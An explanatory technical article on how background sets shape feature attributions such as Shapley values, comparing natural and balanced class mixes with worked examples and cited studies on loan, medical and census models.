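# Class-Conditional Background Sets for Explaining Classifiers

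## What is a background set, and what does it do in an explanation?

A classifier takes the features of a case, such as a borrower's income or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and computes a score for each class it can assign. The scores are usually probabilities, or the raw numbers that the model turns into probabilities at its last step. People often want to know why a score is high, as when a loan officer sees a high score for default. Feature attribution, a common family of methods for explaining a score, gives each feature a number that is positive if the feature raised the score and negative if it lowered it.

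*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) compares such an explanation to an itemised receipt and gives one for an invented loan application. The receipt starts at 50%. Income adds 10 percentage points, age subtracts 15, the number of children adds 22 and home ownership subtracts 30, which leaves the applicant with a 37% chance of acceptance, and the lender refuses the loan. The 22 points for children mean little unless the reader knows what number of children the method compared the applicant's with. That number and the starting 50% both depend on a second body of data, the background set, which the receipt does not show.

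### Why removing a feature needs a replacement

The obvious way to find out what a feature contributes is to remove it and compute the score again. Most trained models cannot run with a missing input, so another value has to replace the one removed. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this need to the way people assign blame, which is to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. For a neural network, the paper represents absence with a single substitute input, such as a black image for object recognition or a vector of zeros for text.

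*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) notes that tabular data seldom has a neutral value to substitute for a feature. An income of zero is still a specific income, and so is an average one. Explanation methods therefore usually borrow values from other data points. A reference is one data point whose values replace features of the input being explained, and a background set is the collection of references over which the method averages. Each replacement produces a hybrid input, with some features from the input being explained and the rest from a reference. Some hybrids are unlike any real case, which limits what this procedure can show.

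### The value function and the Shapley value

Let x be the explained case, f the score of the one class in question, and S the set of features that keep their own values. The interventional value function is

v(S) = the average of f(x_S, R_rest) over all references R in the background set,

where x_S stands for the kept features of x and R_rest for the remaining features, filled in from R. If S contains every feature, nothing changes and v(S) is simply f(x). If S is empty, every input is a complete reference and v(S) is the model's average output over the background set. That average is the base value, and it is the opening line on the receipt.

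A rival definition, the conditional value function, fills the gaps only with values that occur together with the kept features in the data. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows a drawback of this with a toy hiring model that recommends every man and no woman. Its inputs are sex and lifting ability, and in the toy data every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, the conditional version gives 0.05 to each feature, although the model ignores lifting ability. The interventional version gives 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting ability. Supporters of the conditional version can reply that it avoids unrealistic inputs, and the choice between the two depends on whether one wants to describe the model or the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent. The interventional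 version is convenient for working with background sets because one can exchange the references without changing the rest of the calculation.

The value function gives a number for every set of features, and one more step turns these into a number for every feature. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, does this as follows. Put the features in some order. Start from the references and switch the features one at a time to the values they have in x, noting how much v changes at each switch. Do the same for every possible order and average the changes for each feature. With d features this comes to

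φ_i = the sum, over all sets S without feature i, of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before feature i in a random order. Within any one order the changes lead from the base value up or down to f(x), so they must add up to the difference, and the averages must as well:

φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_d = f(x) − base value.

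In this rule, the background set determines the base value, and therefore the total divided among the features. Through v(S), it also affects how that total is divided.

A small example from Sarpong and Commey separates the two effects by changing the attributions while the base value stays the same. The model multiplies two features, and the case is (1, 1), with output 1. Against the single reference (0, 0), neither feature raises the output without the other, so the Shapley value gives each ½. If the reference is (1, 0) instead, its output is also 0, so the total to share is still 1. But the first feature has the same value in the reference as in the case, so it gets 0 and the second feature gets 1.

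Exact calculation needs v for all 2^d sets of features. Sarpong and Commey judge this infeasible in general beyond about twenty features, so software works with a sample of the sets. Geada and colleagues count at least n × b runs of the model for n sampled sets and b references, which is why practitioners often use only about 100 references.

### A model that only adds

Geada and colleagues demonstrate the effect of the background with a model simple enough to check by hand, which returns the sum of its four inputs. For x = (1, 2, 3, 4), the output is 10. They explain this output once with a background of zeros and once with a background of 100 data points drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 10.

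| | Value in the case | Attribution, zero background | Attribution, uniform background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 | −3.85 |
| Feature 2 | 2 | 2 | −3.23 |
| Feature 3 | 3 | 3 | −2.34 |
| Feature 4 | 4 | 4 | −0.93 |
| Base value | | 0 | 20.36 |
| Base value plus attributions | | 10 | 10.01 (rounding) |

In a model that only adds its features, switching feature i from the background to the case changes the output by the same amount whatever the values of the other features. The attribution is therefore x_i minus the average of feature i in the background. With a background of zeros, the average is 0 and the attribution is x_i itself. With the random draws, the averages were close to 5, the midpoint of the range, so all four values in the case were below average and all four attributions were negative. With many more draws, the attributions would approach −4, −3, −2 and −1, and the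 base value would approach 20.

Both columns use the same model, case and output, and differ only in the comparison. Geada and colleagues call the second set of numbers correct but less intuitive, and a poor reflection of how the model works. The numbers are less intuitive, but it is harder to accept that they reflect the model poorly. In both columns, one extra unit of a feature adds exactly one unit of output, which fully describes this model. The change in background only moves the point from which the method counts. Geada and colleagues also concede that the zero background works so well here because they knew in advance that the model was a sum, and nobody knows that about a model that needs explaining.

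### An attribution as a contrast

Merrick and Taly build their account on the idea that if every attribution is a comparison, one can choose the comparison deliberately. They first show that the Shapley attribution for a background set equals the average of the attributions against each of its references alone. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) prove the same result in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. It holds because v is an average over references and the Shapley formula is linear, only adding values of v and multiplying them by fixed weights. An attribution against one reference explains why the score of x differs from the score of that reference, so an attribution against a background set is the average of many such pairwise explanations.

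Merrick and Taly then draw on psychology, where several researchers hold that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. Which outcome counts as normal depends on who is asking. If a student wonders why grading software gave an essay a B+, the right references are the essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than all the essays. So the person who wants the explanation should choose the references and include them in the question, as in "Why did this essay get a B+, compared with the essays that got an A−?"

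In their loan example, the choice of background set changed which features appeared to matter. A model trained on data from Lending Club, an American loan platform, gave one high-income applicant a default risk score of 0.28, enough for a refusal. The base value was 0.14 when the background set was all applications, and nearly all of the difference was attributed to the number of recently opened accounts (0.10) and one other feature (0.03). Credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income each got 0.00. When the background set was accepted applications only, the base value fell to 0.05 and those three features got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Recent accounts still ranked first, at 0.11. The figures are small and concern one applicant, but an applicant who saw only the first explanation would conclude that income and debt played no part.

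Chen and colleagues give a medical example in which changing the background set changes the explanation more. Their network predicted the risk of death within 15 years, and it rated a 67-year-old man as high risk. His age and sex accounted for most of that risk when he was compared with the general population, but they no longer contributed when he was compared with men over 60. By that second comparison, he may have had no particular cause for concern. A doctor would more likely want the comparison with men over 60.

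It is less certain whether readers find such contrasts helpful. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of the Shapley value in a study with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, and 3,735 case reviews. One version restricted the background to data points whose model output fell in a chosen range, which is similar to choosing references by class. Its explanations scored highest on computed measures of contrast and of concentration on a few features, but the professional analysts consistently rated them confusing. This may be partly because the screen layout was the same for every version, since a contrast is hard to interpret when readers aren't told what the case is being compared with.

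Averaging over references can also hide large attributions, because positive and negative values can cancel out. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had a mean attribution of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals, but it had the largest attribution more than 60% of the time when the references were used individually. Sampling the references adds a separate uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the hour's mean attribution was −36 to 15 with 100 random references, and it narrowed to between 0 and 5.1 with the full test set.

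This second kind of variation should be kept separate from the first. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly explained the same credit decision by the same trained model, with a fresh sample of 100 references each time, and reported two runs that shared none of their top three features. SHAP is the most widely used software for Shapley attributions. Some of the variation came from the sampling of feature sets, which they could not fully control. Using more references would reduce the noise from sampling the background, but it would not remove the difference between using all applicants and using accepted applicants because, as Hwang and colleagues stress, a different background distribution defines a different quantity to estimate.

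### References in other methods

Shapley values are not the only attributions that need a reference. Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, moves in a straight line from a reference r to the case x and averages the slope of the score along the way:

attribution of feature i = (x_i − r_i) × the average of ∂f/∂x_i between r and x.

These attributions add up to f(x) − f(r). The inputs along the line are blends of the two data points, whereas the Shapley value uses hybrids. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes DeepLIFT, which runs the network on both inputs, takes the difference in activation at every neuron, and passes the difference in the final score back through the layers to the features. Its contributions also add up to f(x) − f(r). The paper suggests choosing a reference by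 asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" It reports sensible results for DNA sequences from averaging over several shuffled copies of each sequence.

Feature ablation is the simplest of these methods. It replaces one feature at a time with its reference value and records the drop in the score. These drops need not add up to the total change in the score. In the multiplication example, with zeros as the reference, replacing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0, so each feature gets credit for the full 1.

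Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a reference whose score is close to zero, so that readers can treat the attributions as dividing up the output itself. If a classifier's scores are probabilities, no input can score close to zero for every class, because the scores sum to one. Even a natural-looking blank has side effects. In the formula above, a feature with the same value in the case and the reference gets exactly 0, so black pixels get no credit when the reference is a black image. Chen and colleagues saw this in a handful of small photographs. DeepLIFT gave dark regions low attributions when the reference was all zeros, and the pattern disappeared when they used 1,000 random references.

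### Two sets of data and two classes

The explained cases are the inputs that receive attributions, and they are distinct from the background set even when both come from the same file. In their mortality study, Chen and colleagues explained predictions for 8,023 people using a background set of 1,000 random references. Adding more people who died to the background set would change each person's attributions, whereas adding them to the explained cases would change a summary chart of the results but leave each person's attributions as they were.

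A similar confusion surrounds the phrase "class-specific attribution", which can refer to either of two classes. The output class is the class whose score is under explanation. The reference class is the class that supplies the references. A class-conditional background set takes all its references from one class, and a per-class attribution explains one fixed output against such a set. For output class c and reference class k the sum rule becomes

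φ_1 + … + φ_d = f_c(x) − the average of f_c over references from class k,

so a classifier with ten classes allows a hundred different attributions of a single case. A background set can also combine classes, either as a natural mix, with the class proportions of the data, or as a balanced mix, in which every reference class has the same total weight; the proportions affect the result, since they decide how much each class counts in the average.

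Changing the output class is different from changing the reference class. Changing the output class keeps the same hybrid inputs but explains a different score. With two classes whose probabilities sum to one, this only reverses the sign of every attribution, because an increase in one score is an equal decrease in the other. Changing the reference class produces new hybrid inputs and a new base value. For the refused loan applicant, this moved the debt ratio's attribution from 0.00 to 0.03 while the explained output stayed the same, which reversing the sign could not have done.

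## How does a dominant class shift attributions, and is that a bias?

If nine out of ten references come from one class, an explanation against the whole background set is mostly an explanation against that class. The size of the effect on each feature follows from Chen and colleagues' first theorem, an averaging result.

### From single references to class shares

Take a background set of n references, r_1 to r_n, and write φ_i(r_j) for the attribution of feature i against r_j alone. Because the Shapley formula is linear, the attribution against the whole set is the average of these:

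φ_i = [ φ_i(r_1) + … + φ_i(r_n) ] / n.

Now sort the references by class. Let share_k be the fraction of references that come from class k, and let a_k be the per-class attribution of feature i, which is the average of φ_i(r_j) over the references in that class. Then

φ_i under the mix = the sum over all classes k of share_k × a_k.

In a balanced mix of K classes every share is 1/K. Subtracting one mix from the other gives

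natural − balanced = the sum over all classes k of (share_k − 1/K) × a_k.

The bracketed terms sum to zero, so a feature that has the same attribution against every class keeps that attribution under any mix of classes. For other features, the change grows with the imbalance between the classes and with the distance between the per-class attributions.

All of this depends on the interventional value function. In the conditional version, which references count depends on which features are in S, so the class shares change with S. Separately, Merrick and Taly leave the conditional version out of their general formula because it can give credit to a feature the model ignores.

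### Three classes with one reference each

The model f = x1 · x2 from earlier outputs 1 for the case (1, 1). Suppose three classes each contribute one reference. The attributions against the first two references, (0, 0) and (1, 0), are the ones from Sarpong and Commey's example. The third reference is identical to the case, so there is no difference to explain and both features get 0.

| | Share | Reference | Output or base value | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
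|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common class | 90% | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rare class | 8% | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Target class | 2% | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural mix | | | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Balanced mix | | | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.5 |

Feature 1 gets 0.9 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.04 under the natural mix, which is 4% of the total. Under the balanced mix it gets a quarter of the total. Yet the model treats its two features identically, and both have the value 1 in this case. Feature 1 gets so little under the natural mix because its value matches the common class, so 90% of the references contribute exactly 0. If the common reference were (0, 1) instead, the two features' attributions would swap.

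Merrick and Taly found the same pattern in a second version of their hiring model, which recommends only men who lift well. If male and lifts well are each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, this model's output is also the product of its inputs. In their toy data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. For a man who lifts well, the interventional method attributes 0.05 to sex and 0.45 to lifting ability, and the mixture formula gives the same numbers. They conclude that the method attributes too little to features whose values are common in the background data.

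Attributions must be computed against each reference separately and then averaged. Chen and colleagues corrected an earlier version of DeepSHAP, a Shapley method for neural networks, which first averaged all the references into one artificial input and then explained the case against that input. In the example, the equally weighted average of the three references is (0.67, 0.33). The attributions against it are 0.22 and 0.56, compared with 0.167 and 0.5 for the balanced mix.

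### The same arithmetic on census data

Merrick and Taly studied a model trained on the Adult Income data, a standard set of census records, and their results can be used to check the formula. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the example is a well-educated person with a surprisingly low score of about 0.06. They computed the attributions against many single references and used a clustering algorithm to sort the references into five groups with similar attributions. The table gives three of the five features, and its last row applies equal weights to their figures.

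| Group of references | Share | Average score | Capital gain | Marital status | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.01 | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.70 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | 0.01 | −0.14 | −0.47 |
| All references, natural shares | | 0.24 | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
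| Equal weight for each group | | 0.54 | −0.14 | −0.15 | −0.12 |

Capital gain behaves like feature 1 in the product model. The person has no capital gain, and neither do more than 90% of the people in the data, so nearly all references contribute nothing. In the small third group it accounts for most of the difference in score, but 4.4% of −0.70 is only −0.03. Education almost disappears too, but because a positive value in one group offsets negative values in others.

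The algorithm grouped references with similar attributions, regardless of class, which tends to make the groups differ as much as possible. Grouping the same people by income class would probably produce attributions that differ less between groups, so the choice of mix would matter less.

### When the model only adds

In an additive model the effect of the class mix is much simpler. Let f(x) = g_1(x_1) + … + g_d(x_d), where each g_i is a function of one feature. As with a plain sum, the attribution of feature i is g_i(x_i) minus the average of g_i over the background set. If m_k is the average of g_i in class k, then

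natural − balanced = − the sum over all classes k of (share_k − 1/K) × m_k.

The case being explained does not appear on the right-hand side, so changing the background's class mix shifts feature i's attribution by the same amount in every case.

Suppose the model is x1 + x2 and the data has two classes. The first class makes up 90% of the data and has average feature values of 0 and 4. The second class has averages of 4 and 0. For the case (3, 3), a background set with the natural class mix gives attributions of 2.6 and −0.6, and one with a balanced mix gives 1 and 1. For (5, 3), the natural mix gives 4.6 and −0.6, and the balanced mix gives 3 and 1. In both cases, switching to the balanced mix lowers the first feature's attribution by 1.6 and raises the second's by 1.6.

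A plot of the attribution against the feature's value would therefore shift up or down without changing shape, and comparisons between two people on one feature would not change. But the constant differs between features, so the ranking and signs of the features within a single explanation can change. In this example, the second feature goes from lowering the score to raising it. The base value is 4 under both mixes, so attributions can change even when the base value does not.

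Few classifiers are additive in their probabilities. Logistic regression is additive in the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a class divided by the probability of its absence. Converting log-odds to probabilities is nonlinear, so the shift in a feature's attribution is no longer constant across cases. The shift also varies when features interact. In the product model, switching from the natural to the balanced mix adds 0.13 to feature 1's attribution for the case (1, 1) but subtracts 0.03 for the case (0, 1).

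### Two meanings of bias

Practitioners who call an unbalanced background biased may mean that it makes the wrong comparison or that it estimates the right one poorly. The quantity that a calculation aims to estimate is called its estimand. The natural mix and the balanced mix have different estimands, and the values of 0.04 and 0.167 for feature 1 are both exact. Estimation error is the difference between an estimand and the value computed from a particular sample of references. A larger sample reduces this error but not the difference between the two estimands.

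An explanation can also be very stable but estimate a different quantity from the one its user had in mind. Hwang and colleagues tested K-means, which replaces the training data with a small number of cluster centres, on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. Repeated runs agreed closely. But for a decision tree, 89% of the K-means explanations differed from the full-data explanation on the top three features by more than the study's threshold, compared with 6% of the explanations from random samples. However, Geada and colleagues found that K-means, random samples and the full training data gave very similar explanations of a house price model.

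Estimation error is easy to see when a class is rare. Suppose 4.4% of cases are positive and the software draws 100 references at random. The sample will contain 4.4 positives on average, but there is about a 6% chance of drawing at most one and about a 7% chance of drawing eight or more. Two analysts following the same procedure could therefore end up with positive shares of 1% and 8%.

With two classes, the wrong share alone produces an error of

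(share in the sample − true share) × (attribution against positives − attribution against negatives).

The share in the sample is typically off by about 0.02. If the two per-class attributions of a feature differ by 0.5, the resulting error is about 0.01, which is small for a feature with an attribution of 0.3. The error matters much more for a feature that depends on the rare references. In the census example, the third group also has a share of 4.4%. The attribution of capital gain would be near −0.01 with one reference from that group in the sample, and near −0.06 with eight. The per-class attribution against the positives is affected most, because it rests on a single data point if the sample contains one positive and cannot be computed if it contains none.

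The number of positives is only one source of noise, because references within a class also differ from each other. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured the combined effect with a network that predicts death in intensive care. For each size of background set, they drew 100 random samples from the training data and explained the same 13,476 admissions with each one. Their totals imply that the attribution of age typically varied by about 0.11 with 100 references and about 0.03 with 1,000. The ranking of the variables also became steadier, although the exact order still changed between samples of 1,000. Every sample came from the same training data, so using more references reduced the error without changing the comparison.

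Hwang and colleagues found that such noise can change which feature ranks first. In the Give Me Some Credit data, 6.7% of borrowers are positive, meaning they fell seriously behind on payments. With 100 random references and a transformer network, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. The calculation covered all 1,024 sets of the ten features, so the differences probably came from sampling the references. The leading feature kept its place in 70.2% of runs on this dataset, compared with 96% to 97% on two datasets with around 30% positives. The datasets also differ in ways other than the share of positives, and Hwang and colleagues do not claim that imbalance caused the instability.

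Drawing a fixed number of rows from each class, in proportion to its size, remedies poor representation of a rare class without changing the estimand. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) compares this design with uniform sampling for choosing forecasting models' training subsets, which poses the same sampling problem. Both designs give unbiased estimates of the full-data total. For the same number of rows, the stratified estimate is less variable in the paper's rare-event setting, because uniform sampling leaves the number of positives to chance.

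They also treat the number of rows from a class and the weight of each row as separate decisions. An analyst can draw 50 positives and 50 negatives, give the positives a total weight of 4.4% and the negatives 95.6%, and still estimate the natural mix. The risk that a random sample will miss the rare class is therefore a reason to sample more carefully, but not by itself a reason to prefer the balanced mix.

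### Does imbalance inflate the attributions of the minority class?

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, instead treat the natural mix as a source of bias. They argue that a dominant class gives minority cases a much lower baseline and will "probably lead to overestimate their SHAP values". The sum rule makes it possible to check this claim without an experiment.

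Let π be the share of the minority class among two classes. Let m_1 be the average score for the minority class among minority references, and m_0 the average of the same score among majority references. The natural base value is π × m_1 + (1 − π) × m_0, and the balanced one is halfway between m_1 and m_0. The difference is

balanced base value − natural base value = (½ − π) × (m_1 − m_0).

This difference is positive when the minority share is below one half and the model gives minority cases higher scores on average. Liu and colleagues are therefore right, at least, that the natural mix has the lower base value and that the attributions, which add up to f(x) minus the base value, have a total that is higher by the same amount.

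However, the natural mix raises the total for every explained case. In the three-class example, it raises the total from 0.67 under the balanced mix to 0.98 for the minority case (1, 1), and from −0.33 to −0.02 for the majority case (1, 0), whose output is 0. Both increases are 0.31, but the total moves further from zero for the minority case and closer to zero for the majority case.

A larger total does not always mean a larger attribution for each feature. Feature 1's attribution falls from 0.167 under the balanced mix to 0.04 under the natural mix, even though the total rises. So the claim holds for the sum but can be wrong for a single feature, which is what people usually read off an explanation. The word "overestimate" also assumes a correct value that the natural mix exceeds. The balanced mix can provide that value only if there is already a reason to prefer its comparison.

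Rai, He and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, that imbalance shrinks the attributions of minority cases. They trained models to predict lung cancer on sets of 13,460 patients, in which the number with cancer ranged from 6,730 (half) down to 82. Each set produced a different model, whereas Liu and colleagues kept one model and changed the background.

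An idealised calculation shows why changing the model can have the opposite result. Suppose a model trained on balanced data gives a patient an 80% chance of cancer (odds of 4 to 1). A perfectly calibrated model trained on the set with 82 cancers would give the same patient about 2.4%, because cancer is so rare in that set. If each background has the class mix of its model's training set, the base values are about 0.5 and 0.006, and the total to divide among the features falls from 0.30 to about 0.02. The evidence about the patient is the same in both models, so on the log-odds scale their scores would differ by the same constant for every input, and with a shared background their attributions would be identical.

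Rai and colleagues argue that a lower prediction shrinks the Shapley values by lowering the value function. This explanation is incomplete because the Shapley formula uses only differences between values of v, so lowering them all equally would leave the Shapley values unchanged. The attributions shrink overall only if f(x) falls by more than the base value, as it does in the calculation above.

### For and against natural proportions

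Neither mix is arithmetically wrong, so the choice depends on which comparison is worth making. One argument for the natural mix is that its base value is the average score in the population that the data represent. A doctor can say that the average patient has a risk of 9% and this patient has a risk of 40%, and the attributions account for the 31-point difference. With a balanced mix, the base value is the average score in a hypothetical hospital where half of the patients die.

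Class frequency can also help make an explanation useful. Merrick and Taly cite psychologists who believe that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If so, a background made up mostly of normal cases suits a surprising outcome. For the rare outcomes that people most often ask about, the natural mix comes close to an explicit comparison with the majority class. In the three-class example, the natural mix gives 0.04 and 0.94, and the majority class alone gives 0 and 1.

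Ignoring how often feature values occur can distort attributions. Merrick and Taly also explained the census case against values drawn evenly from each feature's whole range, so common and uncommon values counted equally. Almost every artificial reference then had a capital gain, and that feature received an attribution of −0.79, while no other exceeded 0.04 in magnitude. A balanced mix is much milder because it equalises only the classes and keeps the frequencies within each class. But it still reduces the influence of frequency, since a class with a handful of odd members gets the same weight as one with thousands of ordinary members.

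The main argument for balancing is that class proportions often have nothing to do with the model or the case. Suppose the rare class in the example grows from 8% to 16% of the data and the common class shrinks to 82%. The attribution of feature 1 doubles from 0.04 to 0.08, although the model, the case and the members of each class stay the same. Two hospitals that use the same model could give the same patient different explanations because one admits more severe cases. A balanced mix would give both hospitals the same attributions, as long as the patients in each class were alike across the two hospitals.

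The class proportions in a data file may not be the natural ones. In the cohort that Rai and colleagues used, 0.6% of patients had lung cancer, but their balanced training set had as many patients with cancer as without. Someone who used that training set as the background without checking how it was built would mistake a balanced mix for the population's. To get the natural mix, they would have to weight the references so that patients with cancer counted for 0.6% of the total.

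The balanced mix is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on how the classes are divided. If we split the common class in the example into two classes that both have the reference (1, 0), each of the four classes gets a quarter of the weight, and the balanced attributions change from 0.167 and 0.5 to 0.125 and 0.625. The natural mix stays at 0.04 and 0.94, since the two new classes together have the same share as the old one. This dependence hardly matters with two clearly defined outcomes, such as death and survival. It is a serious weakness when the classes are chosen for convenience, as in a product catalogue or a set of image labels, where someone might divide dogs into a hundred breeds and leave all cars in one class.

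The natural mix therefore suits questions about how a case differs from the population in which the model will run, provided the background has that population's class proportions. The balanced mix is easier to defend when the classes have a fixed meaning and the explanations must be comparable across places or years with different class proportions. Neither is a good default for a majority case, such as an ordinary borrower who wants to know why the lender approved the loan. The natural mix compares that borrower mostly with other approved borrowers, which leaves almost nothing to explain, and the balanced mix still puts half its weight on the same comparison.

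## How are separate class sets built and averaged?

With a separate background set for each class, an analyst can compute the per-class attributions before choosing between a natural and a balanced mix. The class weights enter only in the last step, when those attributions are averaged.

### The procedure

For one explained case and K reference classes, the steps are:

1. Choose the output class and the scale of its score, such as probability or log-odds, and keep both fixed throughout.
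2. Sort the available reference data by class.
3. Draw m references from each class.
4. Compute the attributions of the case against each class's references, along with each class's base value.
5. Compare the results across classes.
6. Average the attributions and the base values with the same stated weights.

Software for multi-class classifiers usually returns attributions for every output at once, so it is easy to average explanations of different scores by mistake. This would happen if someone explained the "cat" score against pictures of cats and the "dog" score against pictures of dogs, then averaged the results.

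*Shapley in Context* (2026), which explains classifiers of financial text, treats each class's probability as a separate function and also explains the gap between two outputs, f_i − f_j. By linearity, the attributions for the gap are those for f_i minus those for f_j. The fixed output can be either a single score or a gap, provided it is the same for every reference class.

The sum rule gives a quick check on each class's results. In the three-class example, the common class and the rare class both have a base value of 0, so each class's attributions must add up to 1.

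### Labels or predictions

The classes in the second step can be the true labels or the model's own predictions. Merrick and Taly's group of accepted loan applications was defined by prediction, since the model's score determined which applications were accepted. nliulab's *BalanceSHAP*, the software that accompanies the study by Liu and colleagues, sorts by true label.

The choice between labelled and predicted classes matters most when the model makes many mistakes. Suppose a model catches half of a lender's past defaulters, with an average score of 0.7, and misses the other half, with an average of 0.1. The base value for labelled defaulters is then 0.4. A set of predicted defaulters would leave out the ones the model missed and include people it flagged who had repaid.

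Building the sets from predictions suits a refused applicant who wants to know what separates her from the people the lender accepted, because the lender acted on the scores. Labels are better for comparing two models, since they stay the same when the model changes. They are also safer for rare outcomes, because a well-calibrated model of an event that happens to 2% of people may never score anyone above one half, which would leave the predicted positive class empty.

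Another option, tested by Hwang and colleagues, is to divide the training data into fifths by predicted probability and draw 20 references from each fifth. Because each bin holds about 20% of the data, equal draws roughly preserve the natural class mix instead of balancing it. In the Give Me Some Credit data, where 6.7% of borrowers are positive, positives can make up at most about a third of the top bin.

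### Choosing references within a class

Random rows from the class are the simplest choice, and the average attribution over them is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole class. For larger problems, SHAP's documentation suggests using a single reference or a K-means summary of the data.

K-means needs more care than this advice implies. The version that Hwang and colleagues tested rounds each feature of a cluster centre to the nearest value in the data, but the combination of values may not match any real person. The same centres also amount to different background sets in Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP, because the two programs weight them differently. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, weights each centre by the size of its cluster. Permutation SHAP, which switches features in random orders, gives every centre the same weight, so a cluster of ten unusual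 people counts as much as a cluster of ten thousand.

Running K-means within each class prevents a centre from blending members of two classes, but both problems remain. On the credit data, the K-means attributions were on average about three to eight times further from the full-data attributions than those from random rows. Hwang and colleagues also tried kernel thinning, which selects real rows that together resemble the full data. In the earlier decision-tree test, 16% of the explanations based on kernel thinning exceeded the threshold, far fewer than with K-means but more than with random rows. Random rows are therefore a sound default, and K-means is best kept for cases where only a few references can be used.

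If a class has fewer than m members, the analyst can use all of them, since drawing the same row twice adds no information. The references should exclude the case being explained, because it would contribute 0 to every feature's attribution. In a class of five, including it would shrink every attribution by a fifth.

Merrick and Taly give a formula for the uncertainty that comes from sampling references. The 95% confidence interval is the mean attribution plus or minus 1.96 × s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the attributions against single references and n is the number of references. For a weighted average of classes, s / √n becomes

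√( the sum over all classes k of w_k² × s_k² / n_k ),

where w_k is the weight of class k.

Suppose two classes each have an s of 0.3, but one has 100 references and the other has five. Their intervals are ±0.06 and ±0.26, and the second is probably too narrow because the formula assumes a large sample. Averaging the classes with equal weights gives an interval of ±0.13, while giving the small class a weight of only 2% gives ±0.06. Equal weighting therefore makes the average much more uncertain when a class is poorly sampled. If the five references are the entire class and the question concerns only them, they add no sampling uncertainty.

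### What it costs

The number of model runs depends on the total number of references, K × m, and dividing them into classes adds no runs. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 borrowers with 100 references and 1,024 sets of features, or about 920 million hybrid inputs. At that rate, ten classes would take about ten days with 100 references each, or 24 hours with ten each. Explaining a second output class needs no more model runs, because a classifier normally computes all its class scores together.

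For a decision tree, the usual calculation takes time proportional to the number of explained cases multiplied by the number of references. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) first counts how many references match each pattern of decisions on each path from the root to a leaf. The software can then look up the result for each case, so the time per case no longer depends on the number of references. The derivation uses only linearity, so keeping a separate count for each class should give per-class attributions in the same way.

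### Why an equal average matches one balanced background

Suppose each class supplies m references and the analyst pools all K × m of them with equal weight. Every class then makes up 1/K of the pooled set. Putting that share into the earlier formula for a mix of classes gives

φ_i under the balanced background = [ φ_i against class 1 + … + φ_i against class K ] / K.

The base values average in the same way, since each is a mean output over its references. The proof holds for any model and any correlations between features.

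In the three-class example, pooling all three references gives the same attributions as averaging the three per-class attributions. With the pooled set, v is 1/3 when neither feature has its own value, 1/3 when only feature 1 does, 2/3 when only feature 2 does, and 1 when both do. Feature 1 adds 0 if it comes first and 1/3 if it comes second, which averages to 1/6. Feature 2 adds 1/3 if it comes first and 2/3 if it comes second, which averages to 1/2.

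The match is exact only if both calculations use the same references and either cover all sets of features or sample the same ones. When classes differ in size, each of the n_k references from class k must have a weight of 1 / (K × n_k) in the pooled set, or the largest class dominates again. Some software accepts such weights, including the R package *kernelshap*. With software that doesn't, separate runs are easier.

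BalanceSHAP draws one pooled set, which in its demonstration contains 1,000 references, half of them from the minority class. Explaining each case against the two groups of 500 separately, then averaging the two results, would give the same values from the same number of hybrid inputs and also provide a result for each class.

Searches of preprints found no experiment that directly compares per-class averaging with one balanced background. With exact interventional Shapley values, such an experiment could only confirm the algebra or reveal a software error. It would be more informative with the approximate methods people use in practice, using the same number of model runs for both approaches.

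### What can be done with separate results

The proof implies that separate sets are no more accurate than one balanced background built from the same references. Their advantages over a random sample of the data are that every class has enough references, and that the analyst can see where the classes disagree and change the weights afterwards.

The additive model x1 + x2 from earlier, with the case (3, 3), shows how much an average can conceal. The attributions are 3 and −1 against the first class and −1 and 3 against the second, so the balanced values of 1 and 1 describe neither comparison. If w is the weight of the first class, the attributions are

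feature 1: 4w − 1, and feature 2: 3 − 4w.

Feature 2 therefore raises the score when the first class has less than 75% of the weight and lowers it when that class has more. An analyst can report this threshold with the average so that readers know how much the sign depends on the class weights.

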